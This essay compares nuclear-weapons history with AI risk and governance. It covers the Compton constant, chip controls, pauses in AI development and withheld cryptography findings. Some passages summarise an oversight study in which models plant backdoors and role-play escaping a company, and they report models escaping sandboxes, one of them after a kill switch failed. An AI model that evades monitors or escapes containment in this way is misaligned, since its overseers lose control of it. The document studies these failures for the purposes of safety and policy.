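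Nuclear weapons brought a leap in power per kilogram because they rearrange nuclei, while chemical explosives rearrange only electrons, and no usable explosive fell in the enormous gap between the two. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* finds that the chain reaction, which either grows or dies out, explains very little of the leap. Even if nuclear weapons had strengthened gradually over the seven years after the discovery of fission, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The article finds no obvious counterpart in AI to this jump.

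Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar view of the physics in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018). He called the case for a nuclear discontinuity much stronger than for any other technology, so he did not think it refuted people who expect most progress to be continuous. His cost figures support the same conclusion as those of AI Impacts. He estimated that the bombs used in the war cost about $10,000 per person killed, counting the whole cost of the Manhattan Project and assuming about 100,000 deaths per bomb. This was roughly his estimate for firebombing. By 1950, he estimated, nuclear weapons were ten times cheaper.

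Christiano also guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to impose its will on its rivals, but that a two-year lead would not. He asked readers who knew the history to correct him. Several did, because the United States had led by just over four years without imposing its will on the Soviet Union.

They disagreed about why. Some thought the United States could have stopped the Soviet programme by force and chose not to. Others doubted that it had the means, because its bombers were slow, Soviet troops could have overrun Western Europe in reply, and it had few bombs. One person put the 1948 arsenal at fewer than a hundred bombs, another at barely a dozen, most of them unusable. AI Impacts counted nine American bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests at Bikini, with four left. American planners also expected the Soviet Union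 to take much longer to build a bomb, so they could not have known that their advantage was about to run out. The early monopoly looks less than decisive on this evidence. One reader added that a four-year lead in tanks, fighters or codebreaking would also have transformed the Second World War, so the figure may be weak evidence about nuclear weapons in particular.

### From impossible to inevitable

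The computer scientist Boaz Barak drew a different lesson about speed in 2023, after reading Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. He argued that the cost of a technical goal falls exponentially, so the goal goes from impossible to inevitable in a fairly short time. The Manhattan Project built the bomb as early as it could, and its haste was expensive. When its managers had to choose between methods, they tried them all at once. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project 15,000 tons of silver for one of the uranium plants. Other countries later built bombs for much less.

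The history of the centrifuge supports him. Ord reports that the wartime projects gave up on using centrifuges to separate uranium. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made them work with fairly minor changes, and the centrifuges proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

Barak inferred that a pause in AI development would probably make little long-term difference. He thought it might even lead several companies or countries to reach the same capability at about the same time, as might have happened with the bomb a few years later if there had been no Manhattan Project. But later bomb programmes were cheaper partly because Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work, and because the Smyth Report and Soviet spies had revealed which methods succeeded. Without the American project, other governments would have had to pay for more of that knowledge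 themselves.

A falling cost is also weak evidence that an outcome is inevitable. Barak wrote that whatever weapon can be built apparently will be, and a reader replied with a list of weapons that nobody had built, including hydrogen bombs larger than any so far and nuclear-powered warships in space. Barak himself noted that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and that this was not preordained. Many more countries could afford them. The history supports his claim that a delay would have lowered the cost of the first bomb, but it doesn't show how much governments could do with the extra years.

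Barak thought physicists had an easier task than AI researchers in one respect, because they could estimate the size and power of a bomb on paper before anyone had made a visible amount of plutonium. He thought nobody could predict the abilities of future AI systems nearly as well.

### A new Manhattan Project

More recent writers have argued over whether to copy the Manhattan Project itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a national American project to build AI far smarter than human experts, and judges it very dangerous and unlikely to meet its aims. It notes that fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project. The parallel is more troubling if, as Belfield argues, the Americans were racing against nobody. Still, the paper finds some advantages in a national project. A later halt would be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate, and a government that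 came to think its project too dangerous could redirect it towards the technology needed to enforce a halt. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for such a change of course, because it went on for months after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb, and only Rotblat left for that reason.

The US Department of Energy used social media to call for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, published by Common Dreams, replied that the original was a warning about what happens when states conscript science. That describes 1944 better than 1939, when scientists were pressing a reluctant government to act.

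a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, turns the relation between government and scientists around. It imagines that a private company owns the first atomic bombs. When the government tries to buy two of them, Oppenheimer explains that the board is uncomfortable with using them on Japanese cities. A company with a veto would have had the power that the objectors in Chicago lacked in 1945, though the real Oppenheimer would have been an odd choice to deliver the refusal, since he had signed the advice to use the bomb.

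The *Scientific American* opinion article *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* argues that the United States ignored Oppenheimer's warning about an arms race and should not repeat the mistake. This is only partly right, because his ideas for international control became the basis of the American offer to the UN in 1946, and Soviet distrust contributed as much to the offer's defeat as Baruch's changes did.

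In March 2026 Yashwant Singh argued that AI has had its equivalent of Einstein's letter but not of the institutional response that followed. The warnings he cites include a 38-page essay from that January by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which Amodei had endorsed. Singh's explanation is that AI is moving faster than the structures available to govern it, and he thinks Einstein's warning worked because it concerned a bounded technology with a specific danger. But Einstein's letter led only to a small committee, and the large response three years later was an effort to build the weapon. A writer who wants institutions to restrain AI would do better to compare the warnings of 2023 and 2026 with Bohr's and Franck's unsuccessful appeals for restraint.

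### Which years, and how many cases

The years a writer compares with the present can determine the conclusion. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, skips the period before Hiroshima and compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of AI companies and one between the United States and China, and calls for a détente based on AI arms control. But by the late 1950s both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs, and the agreements he admires came after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to war. The period therefore offers evidence that armed rivals can agree to limits, but it can't show whether anyone will prepare for a technology before it arrives.

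*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar contrast in work by Boudreaux and colleagues. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

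Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison usually object that AI is general-purpose, that private companies develop it, and that software is hard to detect. She answers that many uses of the comparison do not require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. She argues that people can learn even from a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI, and that old proposals such as international ownership of uranium make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and colleagues proposed one such idea, an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

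She also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of arms races and patent races. In that model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A reader can test that reasoning without believing that AI resembles a bomb. Her review cannot show how often the comparison helps, because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, which would leave out anyone who tried the comparison and gave up.

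Even writers who study the right years carefully have only one case to learn from. Ord calls the bomb something of a natural experiment, because five powers tried to build it during the war. Comparing them helps with technical questions, such as which steps were hardest, but it helps less with how leaders respond to warnings, since all five were fighting the same war. He advises treating the episode as another traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map.

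A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much one case should count. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it estimates the chance of success next time as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If the bomb is the only case and counts as a failure, the estimated chance that elites will handle the next dangerous technology well is one in three. If it counts as a success, as it might for the reader who thought the nuclear record reasonably good, the estimate is two in three. For a reader who has already worked through nine other cases from a list like Muehlhauser's and found five successes, adding the bomb as a failure lowers the estimate only from 55 to 50 per cent.

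## Which features of the nuclear case AI shares

How much weight the single case of nuclear weapons deserves also depends on how closely AI resembles it. AI differs from the bomb in several ways that affect how well people can use a warning. Some make this harder than it was for the physicists, while others give today's developers and governments opportunities that nobody had in 1942.

### Calculating the danger

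When physicists asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. But theory let them calculate an upper limit from the size of the nuclei, and LA-602 used that limit. AI researchers know of no comparable law that limits how well a system can deceive the people testing it, or that relates this ability to the computing power used to train it.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students proposed the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark wants companies to calculate it. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he argued that a figure agreed between several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. He also said he had done such a calculation and found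 a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeated the number as a plain finding.

The research behind it is much narrower. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which one model tried to get away with something and another, typically less capable, tried to stop it. They measured how skill at each game rose with general ability, then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a somewhat stronger one, which would supervise a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If four steps each worked 90 per cent of the time, all four would work only 66 per cent of the time.

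They gave results for a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability between the first supervisor and the final system. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% | 86.5% |
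| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Two of the failure rates are close to 90 per cent, which may be where Tegmark's number came from. But they are failure rates in a game, against an opponent that researchers had told to cheat. To lose control of a real system, three things would have to happen:

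P(loss of control) = P(the AI tries to escape) × P(oversight fails, if it tries) × P(nothing else stops it).

The games provide evidence only about the middle term. If that term is 0.9 and the other two are 0.5 each, the result is about 22 per cent. The other two are guesses, and nobody has a good way to improve them. The estimate for the middle term could also be too low, because oversight did worse as the gap grew, and a superintelligent system might be far more than 400 points ahead.

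The games were also simple. Most of the planted flaws would have been obvious to a human reader, and in the wargame a third model told the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. There is also little sign that companies rely on such oversight methods, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

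Even the number that inspired the Compton constant differs between accounts. Engels and colleagues call the story about Compton "apocryphal" and give his limit as 3 in 100,000. The Guardian gives one in three million, which is 90 times smaller, and Pearl Buck gives three in a million.

Other industries have numerical safety limits. Engels and colleagues cite American rules that require fewer than one fatal aircraft failure per 100,000 hours and less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor core. Engineers can check designs against such limits because they know how often pumps and valves fail. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called structured safety arguments an "aspirational north star" but admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that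 nobody has seen before. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

The risk from AI is therefore harder to calculate. But AI developers can learn from small failures, which the physicists could not do because no minor fire in the air would have warned them of a larger one. AI models have already escaped from test environments without causing a catastrophe. Such incidents don't establish its probability, but they show that particular safeguards fail.

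### Withholding results

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found with AI, neither of which threatened any system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes one attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

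Later findings did concern systems in use, and the company handled them differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found them. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat.

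*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked both companies to halt this research and leave any further work to a small team working closely with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, and it is unclear whether all the companies stopped. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

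The companies were in a similar position to the physicists of 1939, though the joint statement does not mention those physicists. Two laboratories had made related discoveries independently, as Columbia and Paris had, and each had to decide what to reveal while a hostile government might be working on the same problem. The companies found it much easier to agree because they were already talking to the government and to each other, whereas Szilard had to persuade scattered university laboratories by cable, without official backing. The companies also had less to lose by keeping quiet, since neither depends on journal articles for its reputation or income.

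Delay was also more useful in 2026 than in 1939, when there was no defence against a bomb to prepare. New encryption standards based on different mathematics already provide a defence, and every month of silence gives banks and governments more time to adopt them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems over in the first half of 2027. But delay cannot protect encrypted messages that someone recorded years ago and can keep until a method for reading them arrives.

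The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that people come to trust codes that survive attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument holds up regardless of that commercial interest. The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, and two companies found some within months, so a third group may well do the same.

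Szilard drew the same line as Goldwasser, since his scheme held back papers but let experiments continue. The NSA's reported request goes further than anything he proposed. The best argument for it is that a discovery can't be stolen before it is made. That argument is stronger for AI than it was for fission, because a thief who copied the model would get both the result and a system that could work on the next problem.

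In both cases, people noticed a lack of published results. On 28 November, a week before the joint statement, Cook (2026) noted in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, though he saw a reason to doubt it. Soviet physicists had drawn a similar inference during the war from the absence of American papers on fission.

### Stopping to check

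The Manhattan Project continued while its physicists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. It did not need to stop, because they had three years and a calculation on paper endangered nobody. An AI developer may have to stop, because the system it wants to check is already running on its computers.

OpenAI did so twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a further reason, early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules.

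The second pause began on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI says that its frontier training now has no live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

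OpenAI gave up eleven days of its most valuable work in the middle of a commercial race, which is better evidence of willingness to stop than anything in the nuclear record. Arthur Compton said he would have accepted defeat by the Nazis rather than risk humanity's survival, but he never had to make that choice.

Eleven days is long enough to repair a network and perhaps a kill switch, but not to find out why a model tried to get out or whether its successor will. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It was still working on a framework for this when it ended the pause three days later. Both pauses also followed accidents, and stopping after an accident works only while the accidents are small. Teller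 had to ask his question before the first test, because a bad outcome would have left no chance to try again, and he asked it three years before anyone had a bomb to test.

Neither pause kept products off the market. OpenAI launched Astra between the two, and demand was so heavy that it temporarily closed its $200 subscription to new customers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Siddiqui also describes a staff meeting where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, and warns that agreement might be difficult, as it was for Szilard in 1939. OpenAI paused alone nine days after the article appeared. A company can bear an eleven-day delay without its rivals' help, but probably not a year-long one.

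### Uranium and chips

The Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946, would have controlled the bomb by controlling uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, which companies use by the tens of thousands to train and run large models. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments treat these chips much as they treat bomb material, by tracking where each one is and keeping them from dangerous groups. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

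The supply of advanced chips is easier to control than the supply of uranium. Uranium turned out to be found all over the world, whereas nearly all the most advanced chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A government that wants its own supply must first master one of the most difficult manufacturing processes. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they draw as much power as a city.

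In other respects, uranium is easier to control than chips. Better engineering can reduce the uranium needed for a bomb only to a physical minimum, and no such minimum is known for AI. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take about 1,600 four years later. Limits on chips may therefore hold back the strongest systems for years while doing little to stop others from reaching today's level.

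A finished model is also a file, so it can be copied, unlike a kilogram of uranium-235. Anyone who obtains a copy still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than were needed to train it.

The authority's planners wanted any mine outside its control to serve as a danger signal. A data centre cannot serve as one, because hospitals, banks and film studios use the same chips, and owning thousands of them is ordinary business. Governments are also inconsistent about how strict to be. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the models involved, the H200, to approved customers in China.

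### Seeing the rival accurately

The Manhattan Project raced against a German bomb programme that had already shrunk to a research effort. American AI companies, by contrast, certainly have a real rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best OpenAI then sold, and let anyone download it. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. American investors had underestimated DeepSeek even though it was publishing its work. Many then overestimated it, because they took its figure of under $6 million for one training run as the full cost of its research.

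It is much less clear that China's government is racing towards the same goal. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focused on adoption, with a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A published plan cannot rule out a secret project, but it suggests that winning could mean different things in Beijing and in San Francisco. The joint statement on cryptography alluded to this uncertainty when it noted that "American labs are not the only research labs."

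Mistakes about a rival could be more dangerous now than in 1942. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear standoff. If one country tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat largely exists already, so they advise against an American Manhattan Project for AI, which rivals would notice and might attack.

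Their scheme depends on seeing what the other side is doing. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making such a bid, that intelligence would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time, and that it would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there was none. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent.

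Two out of three attacks would hit a country that had made no bid. The numbers are invented, but Allied intelligence on Germany was no better than this for most of the war. Satellites can find a data centre far more easily than Allied agents could find a laboratory in Leipzig, but satellite images don't show what the data centre is running. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend greater openness about AI projects, including inspections, to make such mistakes less likely. This openness would help even a government that rejected the rest of their strategy.

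### Who decides

AI is being developed more openly than the bomb was. Roosevelt confined policy on the bomb to a handful of people, and the public learned of it from the destruction of Hiroshima. AI companies sell their products to anyone who will pay, so reporters, customers and foreign governments can try them, and thousands of people who work on the technology are free to argue about it in public. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why. Siddiqui lists resignations and widely shared warnings by former researchers among the pressures that led OpenAI to consider slowing down.

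AI companies that sell shares to the public face a pressure that General Groves did not. He had to meet a military deadline, but he had no shareholders who could sell if he took a month to check something. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast, and governments that their models were safe. Anthropic had its initial public offering that November, according to *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026).

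Some of the most important decisions about AI concern models the public never sees. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime" and approves of it as smart and proactive. It gives the decisions to people who can test the systems and don't profit from selling them. But outsiders can't tell which models the government stopped, why, or whether it was right. The same problem arose when wartime physicists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because everyone qualified to check the answer worked for the project. Commercial AI began with far more outside scrutiny than the bomb ever had, but it is losing some of that scrutiny as the models become more dangerous.

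### Whether the comparison misleads

Some critics would object to comparing AI with the bomb at all, because a famous analogy shapes people's thinking before anyone examines the details. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that American leaders relied on comparisons with Korea and Munich when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. They chose these cases for their surface likeness to Vietnam and kept using them after advisers pointed out the differences. The bomb is an especially tempting analogy because its story is so well known. Officials who apply it to AI may come to see the technology as a weapon and a foreign country as the enemy, and may then start a race they could have avoided.

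Tegmark's proposal that AI companies estimate a "Compton constant" is reasonable, since a company that cannot estimate a danger should at least have to say so. But he named it after Compton, which gave it the authority of a calculation that probably never took place. Newspapers then presented a result from simplified games as if it were the same kind of number as one calculated from the physics of nitrogen.

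If people dropped the nuclear comparison, they would use another, such as electricity or the internet, and examine it no more carefully. Hatz defends nuclear comparisons on the grounds that many of them do not need AI to resemble a bomb. That defence applies when someone takes a question from the nuclear case rather than an answer. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the use of history to officials at Harvard, offered a more practical remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised anyone tempted by a historical parallel to write down the likenesses and differences before drawing a lesson.

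The number of chips needed for a given model keeps falling, so officials can expect controls on chips to gain them a few years, rather than last as long as the controls on bomb material have. An official who hears only that chips are the new uranium will miss this difference, and may not ask what the government plans to do with those years.
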